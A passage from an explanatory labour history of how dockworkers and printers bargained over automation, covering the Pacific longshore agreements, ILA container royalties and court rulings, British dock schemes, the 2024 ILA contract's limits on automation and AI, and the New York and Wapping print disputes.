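The guarantee covered only men who were fully registered, meaning on the permanent list of workers, when the two sides signed. It paid nothing if hours fell because trade was slack. If the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion.

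The members approved the agreement by 7,882 votes to 3,695. San Francisco, Bridges's base, voted for it by more than six to one, but Los Angeles rejected it by 1,864 to 1,065.

### Was $29 million a good price?

The president of the Los Angeles local thought the dockworkers were getting too little. He estimated that the shipping companies would save $50 million a year and pay the workers a tenth of it. Carlsson puts the saving at about $200 million over the whole life of the agreement, but gives no source.

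Keesling calculated how many extra hours the employers would have had to pay for each year if productivity had stayed at its 1960 level, and valued those hours at each year's labour cost. The total from 1960 to 1977 was nearly $4.1 billion. Applying the same method to Keesling's figures for tonnage, hours and labour costs gives a rough estimate of about $130 million for January 1961 to June 1966, when the first agreement was in force.

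| Source of estimate | Employers' saving, 1961–66 | The fund as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| President of the Los Angeles local (forecast) | $275 million | 11 per cent |
| Carlsson | About $200 million | 15 per cent |
| Calculated from Keesling's figures (labour only) | About $130 million | 22 per cent |

The last estimate leaves out what shipowners saved when their ships spent less time in port. Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation* put that at up to $2,500 a day. But the estimate also credits the agreement with every gain in productivity, including some that would have happened anyway. Longshoremen had been handling sugar in bulk instead of in sacks since the 1940s, for example. Keesling also warns that such indices are crude, because the mix of cargo changes from year to year. Still, even by the most favourable of the three estimates, the workers' fund received less than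 a quarter of the saving.

The $5 million a year was a small expense for the employers, about 5 per cent of what they had spent on longshore labour in 1960. Kossoris even suggested that the longshoremen were paying for the fund themselves by getting such small pay rises. The pay record partly supports him. The basic rate rose by 10 cents an hour in 1958 and 11 cents in 1959, but by only 8 cents in 1960 and 6 cents in 1961. At the earlier pace, it would have been 7 cents higher by the second year. The fund cost the employers about 21 cents for every hour worked, so smaller rises might account for a third of it. But in 1962 the union won 44 cents over three years, so it is hard to argue that the men kept paying after that.

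Between 10,000 and 14,000 men were eligible, depending on whether one uses Carlsson's count of full-time longshoremen in 1966 or Fairley's count of registered workers in 1960, minus the newer recruits. An equal division would have given each man between $2,100 and $2,900, or roughly three to five weeks' guaranteed pay for every year of the agreement. But the division was far from equal. A man who reached 65 in 1962 with enough service received $7,920, while a man of 40 had a promise of work and an income guarantee that he might never use.

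### Heavier loads first, machines later

Longshoremen expected machines, but many got bigger loads instead. They called these "Bridges loads", and complaints about them appeared in graffiti on the piers. *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967) cites the San Francisco local's bulletin for a 20 per cent rise in the accident rate in the first year of the agreement, and reports that the rate on the Atlantic coast fell slightly. Stan Weir was a San Francisco longshoreman and a fierce opponent of Bridges, and a single year's accident figures can mislead, but accidents would be expected to rise if men were lifting more.

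Weir also claimed, not quite correctly, that the agreement had abolished the 2,100-pound limit even for cargo that men moved by hand. The limit still applied where the goods, the method and the number of men were the same as when the union first negotiated it. But an employer could avoid it by adding men or bringing in a machine, and could then set any load within "safe and practical limits".

Across the whole coast, productivity rose slowly at first. On Keesling's figures, longshoremen moved less than 1 per cent more cargo per hour in 1961 than in 1960, and about 11 per cent more in 1962. These averages cover every kind of cargo and every job, so work could have become much harder for the men in the hold without this showing in the figures.

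By 1963 the union was demanding the machines it had once resisted. "The days of sweating on those jobs should be gone," Bridges told the employers, who were reluctant to spend the money. The union filed grievances about the lack of equipment, and in June 1965 won an arbitration order for more forklifts and winches. The old rules had given employers a reason to buy machinery by making hand labour expensive. Without those rules, employers could often raise output more cheaply by making the loads bigger.

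Where machines did arrive, they could greatly reduce the labour needed. Time's reporter watched six men use a tracked vehicle and a vacuum tube to unload 7,000 tons of copra (dried coconut) in nine days. A few years earlier, the job would have taken eighteen men two weeks.

Trade boomed, partly because of military shipments to Vietnam, so longshoremen still had work. When the agreement ended in 1966, the fund still held $13 million. That is close to the $11 million the two sides had set aside for the work rules and the income guarantee, so the guarantee probably cost the fund very little. The union voted to divide the surplus among about 10,000 full-time longshoremen, in bonuses of $1,200 each.

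Under the second agreement, which ran for five years from July 1966, the employers paid $34.5 million. The retirement payment rose to $13,000 for men aged 62 or over with 25 years' service, and the basic rate rose by 90 cents an hour, the largest increase the longshoremen had ever negotiated. But the union gave up the income guarantee, which had cost little in a boom and ended before container traffic took off. Men who put off retiring now lost $83.33 of their payment for each month's delay, up to $3,000.

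Members liked this agreement less than the first. Weir reports that 42 per cent voted against it, and that it lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle. It passed in San Francisco, where retired members could vote.

### The B-men

Some of the people most affected by the agreements had no vote. In 1958 the union and the employers decided to recruit a second class of longshoremen. Existing members were ageing and the employers needed more men for the time being, but both sides expected to need fewer later. The recruits, known as Class B longshoremen or B-men, took the jobs left after the fully registered "A-men" had chosen. San Francisco hired 743 B-men in 1959, about 60 per cent of them black. Many had fathers or other relatives on the docks, and they expected full registration within a few months, as earlier recruits had.

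The union and the employers had privately agreed to put off these promotions for much longer. In the meantime, B-men had to be available on at least 70 per cent of days, even if there was no work. Weir writes that they paid union dues but had to sit in a separate section of the balcony at meetings in San Francisco. They did most of the work deep in the hold, where the bigger loads and the loss of rest periods mattered most. About 200 of the San Francisco B-men had left by the end of 1962.

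In 1963 the union and the employers promoted 467 of the remaining B-men and struck 82 off the register, which ended their careers on the docks. According to Weir, they tried the 82 in secret and did not reveal the charges. The men formed the Longshore Jobs Defense Committee and went to court over the union's duty to represent workers fairly. Their campaign lasted eighteen years.

Lim sees the affair as an example of structural racism. By the committee's count, 85 per cent of the men who lost their jobs were black. According to a union document, about 70 per cent of those promoted were black. The gap is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show why the union and the employers picked these 82 men. Weir's charge of secrecy is serious in any case, because a man cannot defend himself if he does not know what he is accused of.

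Most of the B-men who stayed became full longshoremen after four years. But they could not share in the money paid for the work rules, which was reserved for men who were fully registered in 1960. The joint brochure described later entrants as "not party to the bargain". The B-men hired in 1959 were already working on the docks when the union made that bargain, but they were not party to it because the union did not let them vote. Barnett had warned in the 1920s that a gradual change could shift the loss from incumbent workers to those who came after them, but on the San Francisco docks the two groups worked the same ships at the same time.

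### The union's defence

In 1979 Fairley judged that the agreements had succeeded, because no registered longshoreman had been laid off, earnings had risen, and the new machines had made the work easier. He admitted that the men had suffered a setback, but he called it temporary and blamed it more on unexpected developments than on the plan's design. The number of registered workers fell by about a tenth, from 16,002 in 1960 to 14,381 in 1970.

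The union managed this through attrition. Deaths and normal retirements removed about 4 per cent of the workforce each year, so the union and the employers could shrink it by controlling how many men they let in. Outsiders evidently still wanted the job, as Time reported that some 25,000 people had applied for 2,600 openings in a single year.

Fairley was defending a plan he had helped negotiate, but the main promises to the A-men do seem to have been kept. His argument is weaker against the critics' other complaint, about control. Kossoris found that the hours saved in 1959 and 1960 came from dropping the old practices, not from machinery. Lim concludes that employers wanted above all to decide for themselves how men worked, and that the union sold them this power. Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and well-known writer, objected that one generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited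 from another.

Boyden, in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*, thinks a strike would have got the Pacific dockworkers more. He points to the Atlantic coast, where dockworkers struck repeatedly and kept gangs of eighteen for work that twelve men did on the Pacific. But striking could also go badly, as it did for the ILWU when it finally struck in 1971-72.

### The strike of 1971–72

The 1960 agreement covered work on the docks, but containers let employers move some of that work elsewhere. Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, thinks nobody could have foreseen this in 1960. A factory could fill its own container, and smaller loads could go to a depot miles inland, where other workers packed several customers' goods into one box. Many of those workers belonged to the Teamsters, the truck drivers' and warehouse workers' union. In 1969 the employers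 agreed that ILWU members would pack and unpack these mixed containers, but full loads from factories, which made up the vast majority, were exempt.

The second grievance was over "steady men". Employers wanted the same skilled operators on their expensive cranes every day, so they hired them permanently instead of taking whoever the hiring hall sent. Boyden writes that steady men worked long hours for high earnings while most of the men at the hall got only three days' work a week. The union had built the hall to share work equally, but the new machinery was dividing its members into two groups again.

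About 15,000 longshoremen stopped work on 1 July 1971 in the first coastwide strike in 23 years. In October President Nixon obtained a court order that sent them back for 80 days, and they walked out again on 17 January 1972. They returned in February after a total of 134 days on strike, which made it the longest longshore strike in American history.

Boyden blames the union's leaders for the strike's failure. The strikers had no strike fund and supported themselves by loading military cargo, which kept many of the largest companies' ships sailing at a profit. Union members in Canada, who had a separate contract, handled freight that the employers had diverted from American ports. Boyden thinks Bridges should have stopped both practices, but he concedes that a boycott of military cargo would very likely have led the government to break the strike.

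*Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) records the settlement, which raised the basic rate by 72 cents an hour. The Pay Board, which enforced Nixon's wage controls, cut the increase to 42 cents. The union recovered the other 30 cents in 1974, after controls ended. Employers kept their steady men, though an arbitrator limited the use of each man to 22 days a month.

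The union also regained an income guarantee, of 36 hours' pay a week for A-men and, for the first time, 18 hours for B-men. The employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year, or $100,000 a week. At the agreed rate of $5 an hour, that would have covered about 555 A-men with no work. Under the next contract, in 1973, the men's payments shrank in any week when claims exceeded the money available. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025), the guarantee still protects registered longshoremen who cannot find full-time work, including those who have lost work to technology.

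To help pay for it, the two sides agreed on a container tax. Employers would contribute $1 for each long ton (2,240 pounds) of cargo in containers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port by anyone other than ILWU members. The tax was a royalty like one already in use on the Atlantic coast, but it also made outside labour more expensive. Freight companies that employed Teamsters complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for labour disputes, that the tax was meant to stop shipping lines from using them.

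The agreement took effect in May 1972, and the next day a federal judge ruled the tax illegal, along with the clauses that reserved container work near the ports for the ILWU. The union and the employers returned to their older rule that ILWU members must pack mixed containers. In June a federal judge ruled against that too, and the union was left with a weaker claim to container work than it had before the strike.

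## How did dockworkers elsewhere try to keep their work?

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which kept its large gangs longer than the Pacific union did. Instead of a fixed sum, the ILA asked for a payment on each ton of cargo that arrived in a container somebody else had packed. It also tried to win back some of the packing work, and that dispute reached the Supreme Court twice.

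The Journal of Commerce's *East is West, West is East* describes the ILA as more conservative than Harry Bridges's union, with criminals entrenched in its New York branches in the early 1950s. The ILA's dominant figure from 1953 was Thomas "Teddy" Gleason, whose father and grandfather had also worked on the docks.

### A payment on every ton

Late in 1958, ILA members in New York refused to handle containers packed by non-members away from the pier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) describes the truce that followed. The New York Shipping Association, which bargained for the employers, promised that containers would eliminate no jobs during the current contract. The union then agreed to work for companies that already used containers, and other companies had to give notice before they started using them.

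The contract had less than a year to run. In talks for the next one, the employers accepted that regular dockworkers should get some compensation for lost work, but they wanted to use containers without limit and to decide alone how many men to employ. On 1 October 1959, Gulf coast employers refused to backdate any pay rise, and a strike that began there spread the same day to the whole Atlantic coast, with some 70,000 dockworkers stopping work. A week later the government obtained a court order under the Taft-Hartley Act, which allows the government to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers the nation's health or safety.

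Under the settlement that December, employers could use any containers, and the union could not insist on unpacking them. In return, the gangs stayed the same size, ILA members would do any packing at the pier, and employers would pay a royalty on containers that other people packed elsewhere. The two sides could not agree on a royalty rate, so in November 1960 a panel of three arbitrators set rates ranging from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 a ton on ships fitted largely for containers. Gleason, who sat on the panel, voted against them.

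A container could carry about 13 tons, so the royalty on a full one was at most about $13. A gang of twenty earned that much in 14 minutes at the basic rate, and would have earned far more loading 13 tons by hand. But unlike the Pacific union's $29 million, the royalty grew with container traffic, so the ILA did not have to guess how quickly containers would spread.

Employers still pay the first royalty. The current *Master Contract* between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, keeps it at $1 a ton, although consumer prices are now more than ten times what they were in 1960. The union made up for some of the lost value by winning further royalties, starting in 1971 and 1977. The standard charges now total $5.60 a ton on cargo that ILA members did not pack or unpack. Of that, $2 goes to workers in cash, $2.50 pays for their health care, and most of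 the rest supports local benefit funds. Unlike the Pacific coast's payments for work rules, this money can also go to people who joined the trade long after 1960.

### Twenty men or seventeen?

The 1959 contract had left the standard gang at twenty. In August 1962 the employers asked for gangs of eight to sixteen, and later offered to cut one man a year for three years, to seventeen. Officially, the union answered that "jobs are not negotiable", but Time reported that many union leaders privately admitted that some men were getting $3.02 an hour for standing around. Gleason said employers had spent years trying to get one railway fireman out of a cab or one airline flight engineer out of a cockpit, yet shipowners thought they could throw men out of the gangs "just like that". In the remarks Time printed, he did not argue that the work needed twenty men.

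The dockworkers struck in October, went back under another 80-day order, and struck again two days before Christmas. A board appointed by President Kennedy ended the strike in late January 1963 by postponing the question of gangs while the Labor Department studied how the ports used their workers. The men had been out for 39 days in all.

When bargaining resumed in 1964, the union asked for a guaranteed annual wage and said it might accept smaller gangs in return. An official panel of neutral advisers recommended much the same trade, along with limits on recruitment. The two sides agreed in December, but only after another strike, by 60,000 workers, and another court order. Gangs would shrink to eighteen men in April 1966 and seventeen in October 1967. In exchange, employers would guarantee eligible workers 1,600 hours of work or pay a year. The members voted the agreement down in January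 1965 and struck again. Union officials blamed confusion about the terms, held meetings to explain them, and won a second vote in New York before the end of the month.

To qualify for the guarantee, a New York dockworker needed 700 paid hours in the previous year, or about 88 eight-hour days. If he then got less than 1,600 hours' work, the employers made up the difference at his basic rate, after subtracting holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefit. Each day he refused work or failed to turn up reduced his guarantee by eight hours. In its first full year, from October 1966, the guarantee was worth $5,664.

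Dockworkers at other ports got weaker guarantees. Philadelphia's began at 1,300 hours a year, and Baltimore and the Virginia ports had none until 1969. That year New York's rose to 2,080 hours, or forty hours a week all year, which was worth $9,568 by the autumn of 1970. Boston's guarantee covered the same number of hours but excluded anyone hired after 1 October 1968, so there too the best terms went to existing workers.

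New York's guarantee, unlike the Pacific coast's first one, covered a shortage of work from any cause, so its cost depended on how many men were idle. A man who found 1,000 hours' work in 1970–71 could claim pay for up to 1,080 more, worth $4,968 before deductions. Paying a thousand such men the full amount would have cost about $5 million, nearly as much as the annual limit that Pacific employers placed on their entire guarantee in 1972.

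According to the Journal of Commerce, employers would take on a cost like this because container ships were so expensive that their operators would pay generously to keep them moving. In the appeals court ruling *New York Shipping Association, Inc. v. Federal Maritime Commission*, Friendly (1974) wrote that under New York's 1968 agreement the union "acceded to mechanization in exchange for extensive fringe benefits". Judge Mahoney described the income guarantee in a 1986 case as a way to soften the widespread unemployment that came with containers, and NYSA and ILA's *NYSA-ILA NY Agreement 2004-2010* still provided for a guaranteed-income fund.

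Companies that carried loose or bulk cargo had less reason to pay for labour peace. After the ILA won large across-the-board raises in 1983, many of them turned to non-union workers, and the union's branches in the Gulf and South Atlantic ports lost a lot of work. Gleason had protected the union against this on container ships with a rule that any line hiring ILA members in one port had to hire them in every port it used where the union was present.

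### Who may pack a container?

The royalty paid workers for lost work but did not bring any of it back. In 1967 the union demanded that its members pack and unpack every container that crossed the piers. The employers offered them the containers that were packed inside the port area for several customers, but the union feared that the packing firms would move outside it. About 46,000 dockworkers struck over this and other issues in the autumn of 1968, and again that winter. The New York settlement of February 1969 included Rules on Containers, which set the boundary for this work at 50 miles from the port.

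In their final form, the rules applied to containers that shipping lines owned or leased. ILA members had to pack or unpack these containers at the pier if anyone other than the cargo owner's own employees would otherwise do the work within 50 miles of the port. A factory near New York could have its own staff pack its goods into a container and send it straight to the ship. If it sent a smaller load to a nearby depot that combined several customers' goods, dockworkers had to do the packing. A container packed in Ohio was exempt, and so were imports that spent at least 30 days in a genuine local warehouse. A shipping line owed $1,000 for each container it let through against the rules.

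About 80 per cent of containers still crossed the piers unopened. The dockworkers packed or unpacked the rest, even where this duplicated work that others did inland. Two firms, Dolphin and San Juan, combined small loads for Puerto Rico at depots near New York. Shipping lines that had supplied them with containers incurred about $47,000 in penalties and stopped supplying them. Both firms complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). So did trucking companies that moved goods from containers into their own vehicles near the port.

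### The right to preserve work

American labour law allows a union to pressure its members' own employer, but not to force that employer to stop dealing with another firm. It also bans contracts in which an employer promises a union to boycott another business. On its face, the 50-mile rule was a promise to boycott the packing depots.

The courts, however, had recognised an exception for agreements that preserve work. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld a contract that let carpenters on a building site refuse doors that a factory had already cut to fit, because fitting doors was their traditional job. To qualify, an agreement must aim to keep work that the union's members have traditionally done, and their employer must have the power to assign that work. If the employer has no such power, the union is presumably trying to influence someone else.

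The NLRB decided that the ILA failed the first test. The board defined the disputed work as packing containers away from the pier. Dockworkers had never done that, so the board concluded that the union was trying to take other people's jobs.

In *NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the board had asked about the wrong workers. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that it should have started with what dockworkers did before the container, moving cargo piece by piece between truck and ship, and then considered how closely the work that the rules gave them resembled this. Under the board's approach, he reasoned, no union could ever preserve work that a new technology had moved to another place, since its members would never have done the work there. Marshall also saw no sense in protecting a union that refused a machine outright,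 as the carpenters had refused factory-made doors, while denying protection to one that accepted most containers and bargained over the rest. The court sent the rules back to the board for a fresh decision rather than upholding them at this stage.

The board then approved the rules in general but exempted truckers and warehouses that had handled cargo near the ports before containers arrived. These businesses still had to unload goods for their own reasons, but the container had made the dockworkers' step unnecessary, so the board thought no work was left to preserve in these cases.

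In 1985 the Supreme Court rejected this too, by six votes to three. Justice William Brennan wrote that the loss of work to an invention was "the very premise" of such agreements, so it could hardly make them illegal. He also repeated the 1980 ruling's statement that the effect on workers outside the union was irrelevant, "no matter how severe", as long as the union was really trying to save its own members' jobs.

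The doctrine therefore depends on a union's aim, and the court expressly declined to ask whether the 50-mile rule was an efficient response to the container. The argument about the carpenters is persuasive, because it would be odd for the law to reward only the most stubborn unions. But the doctrine gave no weight to the packers at the depots, who could lose their work to dockworkers without any say in the bargain. The Department of Justice (2024) still relied on both rulings in a case about South Carolina's ports.

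The union won the argument that labour law allowed the 50-mile rule, but lost the rule under shipping law. Shipping lines must not discriminate unfairly between customers, and the rule treated a company that packed its own goods better than one that used a depot. An administrative judge found too little evidence of measurable financial harm to the complaining businesses. The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping, overruled the judge and ordered the lines to stop applying the rule. An appeals court unanimously agreed with the Commission in August 1988. The Department of Justice's *International Longshoremen's Association, et al., Petitioners v. Federal Maritime Commission, et al* (1988), a brief opposing a further appeal, gives the government's reasoning that labour law allowed the union to bargain for the rule but did not allow an employer to break shipping law by agreeing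 to it.

According to the same brief, the union and employers could not enforce the rules consistently until 1983, so a protection that members had struck for in 1968 operated steadily for only a few years. The current ILA contract still has an appendix called Rules on Containers, but it omits the two rules that set the 50-mile limit. The royalty, which charged for the cargo but let its owner send it anywhere, has lasted longer than the attempt to control who did the packing.

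### Britain: security by Act of Parliament

British dockers also lost work to inland depots, but they were protected mainly by the state. For most of the twentieth century they were casual workers, hired for half a day at a time. From 1947 the National Dock Labour Scheme gave registered dockers the sole right to do dock work in the ports it covered, and paid them a small sum if they turned up and found no work. Employers and unions ran the Scheme jointly, so an employer could not easily dismiss a registered man. In September 1967, after an official inquiry under the judge Lord Devlin, each registered docker got a permanent employer.

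This ended casual hiring just as containers were arriving. A docker now had a regular employer, but that employer might soon have no work for him. Companies were packing containers at depots outside the Scheme, often with cheaper labour, and in 1972 dockers began to picket the depots and the lorries that served them. Some of the depot workers belonged to the dockers' own union, the Transport and General Workers' Union.

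In the United States, the packing firms had taken a similar quarrel to the NLRB. The British dispute went to the National Industrial Relations Court, which the Conservative government had just created, and the court ordered the picketing to stop. Five shop stewards refused to obey, and on 21 July the court sent them to Pentonville prison in London. They became known as the Pentonville Five. Dockers, printers and others walked out in protest, and the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, called a one-day general strike. The court released the men on 26 July, before the strike took place.

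Two days later the dockers began a national strike of their own. Jack Jones, their union's leader, and Lord Aldington, chairman of the Port of London Authority, had been working on a settlement in a joint committee. The union's dock delegates rejected the committee's first proposals but accepted improved terms in August. Older and unfit men could leave voluntarily with severance pay of up to £4,000. If a docker's employer closed, another employer in the port had to take him on, so he would not return to a pool of men without regular work.

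The Jones-Aldington terms came close to guaranteeing a job for life, which was more than the ILA ever won. But they did not guarantee that cargo would keep coming to the men's ports, because shipping lines could use ports outside the Scheme. Felixstowe, one of these, grew into Britain's largest container port.

Margaret Thatcher's government announced the end of the Scheme in April 1989, and Parliament abolished it that July. The dockers went on strike, but their union called it off after about three weeks. Men who lost their jobs could receive up to £35,000. Like the English cloth-workers, the dockers had relied on a law that Parliament could repeal, whereas an employer who wanted to end the ILA's royalty would have had to bargain with the union.

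### The strike of October 2024

By the 2020s, dockworkers on the Atlantic coast were contesting cranes and vehicles that could work without anyone on board. In July 2023 Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, showed delegates a video of driverless machines moving containers at a terminal in Los Angeles. According to the video, as reported by S&P Global (2023), automation there and at nearby terminals had eliminated some 600 dockworkers' jobs. The Pacific union had allowed such machines in earlier contracts. Its tentative 2023 agreement specified how many mechanics automated terminals would need, but S&P Global reported that the union was less successful in offsetting its earlier concessions.

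The ILA struck for three days at the start of October 2024. Its members returned to work after employers offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, which would take the top basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reports that the truce depended on an agreement about automation by 15 January. The two sides reached one a week before the deadline. According to the ILA (2025), nearly 99 per cent of its voting members approved the contract in February. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reports that it covers about 24,000 container workers. The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

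Daggett told members that they had "full protections against automation". The contract's actual terms are more mixed:

| Technology | What the contract says |
|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling machines "devoid of human interaction" | Barred |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Barred |
| Automation, AI or quantum computing for clerical work | Barred |
| New remotely operated cranes in the container yard | Allowed, if an ILA operator controls the vertical and horizontal movement of cargo |
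| Yard cranes on rails already in use | Allowed, with staffing as it is now |
| Other new technology | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing and protections, or an arbitrator decides |

The ban on full automation was not new. FreightWaves had reported similar language in the previous contract, which ran from 2018 to 2024. The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6-year contract with accommodations for technology* points out that the union had vowed to accept neither automation nor semi-automation. Remotely operated yard cranes are hard to reconcile with that vow.

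The contract's article on technology has no general rule that ports must hire new workers whenever they add technology, although Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025) reported that they would have to. The article requires employers to protect the existing workforce during the contract, propose staffing for each new machine, and identify any new work the machine creates. Its firmest staffing number is for new yard cranes, each of which must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving both a ship and trucks at the gate. When the terminal is serving only a ship, the two sides settle the number locally, and the union's national leaders and USMX must approve it.

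One operator per crane is still a substantial concession, because remote control would otherwise let one person look after several cranes. An appendix to the contract argues that a trained operator with cameras and sensors can be as precise as an automated system, even in stacks with gaps of only two inches between containers. Like the old standard gang, the rule fixes a number of workers for each machine, but the operator it requires has a job to do.

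The union can delay other new technology but cannot block it permanently. An employer must give notice before buying such technology, and then has 120 days to reach a local agreement. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. If an audit finds that an employer has broken these rules, the employer owes $10,000 a day to the local royalty fund. If an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may withhold its labour.

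The contract forbids employers to use AI for clerical work, but the ban may prove less strict in practice. The contract also refers appointment systems and software that reads text from images to the joint committee, which suggests that the two sides expect to negotiate over some of these tools. Clerks must check every container as it passes through the gate, not from a recording, so a person keeps the task even where a computer already has the information.

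In 2024, new workers started at $27 an hour, while experienced workers earned $45. A new worker normally needs four qualifying years to reach the top rate. This division is milder than the one between A-men and B-men in San Francisco, because every new worker has a published path to full pay.

### Australia's campaign against driverless trucks

In July 2026 the Maritime Union of Australia was campaigning against plans by the ports company DP World to introduce automated trucks at its four Australian container terminals. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* reports the union's estimate that the plans could threaten the jobs of up to a thousand people, about 60 per cent of the company's dockworkers there. The union also objected to software that DP World was testing to draw up work schedules, a task administrative staff normally do.

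For members whose jobs are at risk, the union wants a 28-hour week with no loss of pay, to share out the work that remains as machines take over some of the hours. The ILA made a similar demand in 1962, for a six-hour day at eight hours' pay, and did not get it.

A report by CICTAR, a pro-union group that studies corporate tax, supports the campaign. It found that dockworkers' share of DP World's Australian revenue had fallen from about half to about a third since 2019. The group expects automation to reduce that share further, because the company would employ fewer people while charging its customers the same. But the report also attributes the growth in revenue to higher charges on containers, which can lower the workers' share without any change in their pay or in the machinery. The figures are better evidence that DP World could afford to share its gains than that automation has already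 hurt its workers.

The union cannot lawfully strike until its contract expires in 2028, unless the law changes. It has therefore run advertisements warning other Australians that "your job is next", and is asking the government for controls on AI at work and a stronger right to bargain over new technology.

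## What did printers, miners and musicians ask for?

Dockworkers bargained for several things at once, but three other trades each had one main demand. Printers wanted to run the new machine themselves, coal miners wanted a payment on every ton of coal, and musicians wanted money from the recordings that were taking their jobs.

### Printers: the right to run the machine

When the linotype was new, the International Typographical Union (ITU), which organised printers in the United States and Canada, insisted that its own members operate it at the hand compositors' rate. The union could do so because newspapers still needed hand compositors while they were installing the machines. By 1899 its rules also reserved linotype maintenance in composing rooms for members. The American postal workers' union points out in a history of the trade that faster typesetting let newspapers print more pages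 (APWU 2003). Publishers therefore kept hiring printers even though each one set far more type than before.

By the mid-twentieth century, the ITU's New York branch, known as Big Six, largely ran the composing rooms of the city's newspapers. According to Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2021), the foremen belonged to the union, seniority decided who did which task, and a printer with a steady job could hire a substitute whenever he liked. Publishers brought in new equipment only after negotiating with the union.

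The printers' most notorious work rule required them to set type that nobody needed. An advertiser could send several newspapers ready-made moulds of the same advertisement, and each paper could cast a printing plate from its mould without setting any type. Union contracts still had printers set the advertisement again later, proofread it, correct the mistakes and melt the type down. Printers called this work "bogus". By wasting skilled labour, it removed much of the saving from having advertisements set elsewhere, perhaps by cheaper workers. In 1953 the US Supreme Court ruled that bogus did not break the Taft-Hartley Act's ban on featherbedding, because the Act prohibited only payment for work that nobody did, and the printers had done this work, however useless it was.

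Other print workers thought this attitude was a mistake. TIME's *Labor* lists printers among the workers whose unions resisted technical progress, and contrasts them with the lithographers, who print from flat plates. The lithographers' union voted to put $1 million into developing new printing technology if employers matched it.

The printers' control depended on the linotype needing a printer to run it. With the teletypesetter system, someone at a separate keyboard, possibly in another building, punched a paper tape that operated the linotype. In Solidarity's *Recalling the ITU*, a former printer remembers that when linotype operators at a newspaper called the Tribune refused to switch to the new system, the company won the right to hire trainees off the street. Over time the linotypes disappeared. The operators were unhappy but could say little, because they had replaced hand typesetters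 themselves.

### The New York newspaper strike

New York's publishers wanted more freedom to use punched tape and to start typesetting by photography and computer. Bertram Powers, the newly elected president of Big Six, formed an alliance of ten newspaper unions, and on 8 December 1962 the printers struck some of the city's dailies. The other publishers responded by locking out their own workers.

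Both sides could afford a long dispute. Most of the papers had strike insurance, while the printers drew generous strike pay, partly from a 3 per cent levy on the earnings of ITU members across the country. Members of the other newspaper unions got much less, or nothing. President Kennedy publicly criticised the printers for making excessive demands. The strike ended after 114 days, when the mediator Theodore Kheel proposed terms that both sides accepted:

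- slightly shorter hours, with better pay and benefits
- strict limits on the use of typesetting tape
- no layoffs because of tape
- a share for the printers in whatever the tape saved

Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012) reports that the strike helped kill four newspapers. Tom Wolfe, who worked for one of them, the Herald Tribune, called the strike "absolutely unnecessary". But Powers had won a share of the savings as well as job protection, and he soon sought a large one. When the New York Post wanted to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half the saving in wages. That was more than twice the share Pacific dockworkers had received, even on the estimate most favourable to their employers. According to TIME's *Unions*, the Post's publisher, Dorothy Schiff, replied that her paper was too short of money to pay such an "enormous tribute". She got rid of the computer, so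 there were no savings to share, though the printers had kept their jobs for the time being.

### Jobs for life

By the 1970s newspapers could do without the printers. In September 1973 Powers went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman about the latest photographic typesetting machine. According to an account reproduced by History of Information, the salesman told him that it could make unionised printers irrelevant. The following year, the Daily News printed its paper without the printers during a dispute, then locked them out for eighteen days.

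Powers nevertheless won an eleven-year contract from the Daily News and The New York Times that guaranteed a job for life to every printer who had a steady job or worked as a regular substitute. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts their number at 1,785, of whom 810 worked for the Times. Each also received six months' paid leave. In return, the publishers could automate as much as they wanted, abolish old work rules, ignore seniority when they assigned or retrained people, and shrink the workforce by attrition. Anyone who agreed to retire received a $2,500 bonus.

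This was a buyout of work rules, like the Pacific dockworkers' agreement of 1960, but the printers got most of their compensation as job security. The $2,500 cash bonus was less than a third of what a retiring longshoreman could get in the early 1960s ($7,920), and it gave a printer with a guaranteed job little reason to leave. To persuade about 90 printers with lifetime guarantees to leave, Detroit newspapers later offered $70,000 each and at least some years of free health care, according to the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

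The New York Times produced its last issue by linotype in July 1978, four years after the agreement. Freeman writes that the composing rooms soon became "ghost towns". He calls the printers' security "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but notes that the contract let employers eliminate the jobs that later entrants might have had. The ITU had no new members to replace those who retired, and it survived only by merging with the communications workers. The loss of the printers also weakened the remaining staff, because a strike did much less damage once a few managers could produce an edition. The Daily News and the Post attacked their unions fiercely in the 1990s.

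### Wapping

London's newspaper printers had as much control over their composing rooms as New York's, and in 1986 they lost all of it. Their employer, Rupert Murdoch's News International, published The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and the News of the World. It had fitted out a new plant at Wapping in east London, supposedly for a new evening paper. Journalists there could type their articles straight into a computer, and members of the electricians' union could run much of the equipment.

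The print unions asked for guarantees of jobs for life. News International wanted a legally binding ban on strikes, an end to compulsory union membership, and complete freedom to change how people worked. On 24 January 1986, after talks failed, about 5,500 workers went on strike. The company dismissed them and moved production of all four papers to Wapping. Under British law at the time, an employer who dismissed everyone on strike owed them no redundancy pay. In a leaked letter, the company's solicitors had pointed out that dismissing workers during a strike would be the cheapest way to get rid of the workforce.

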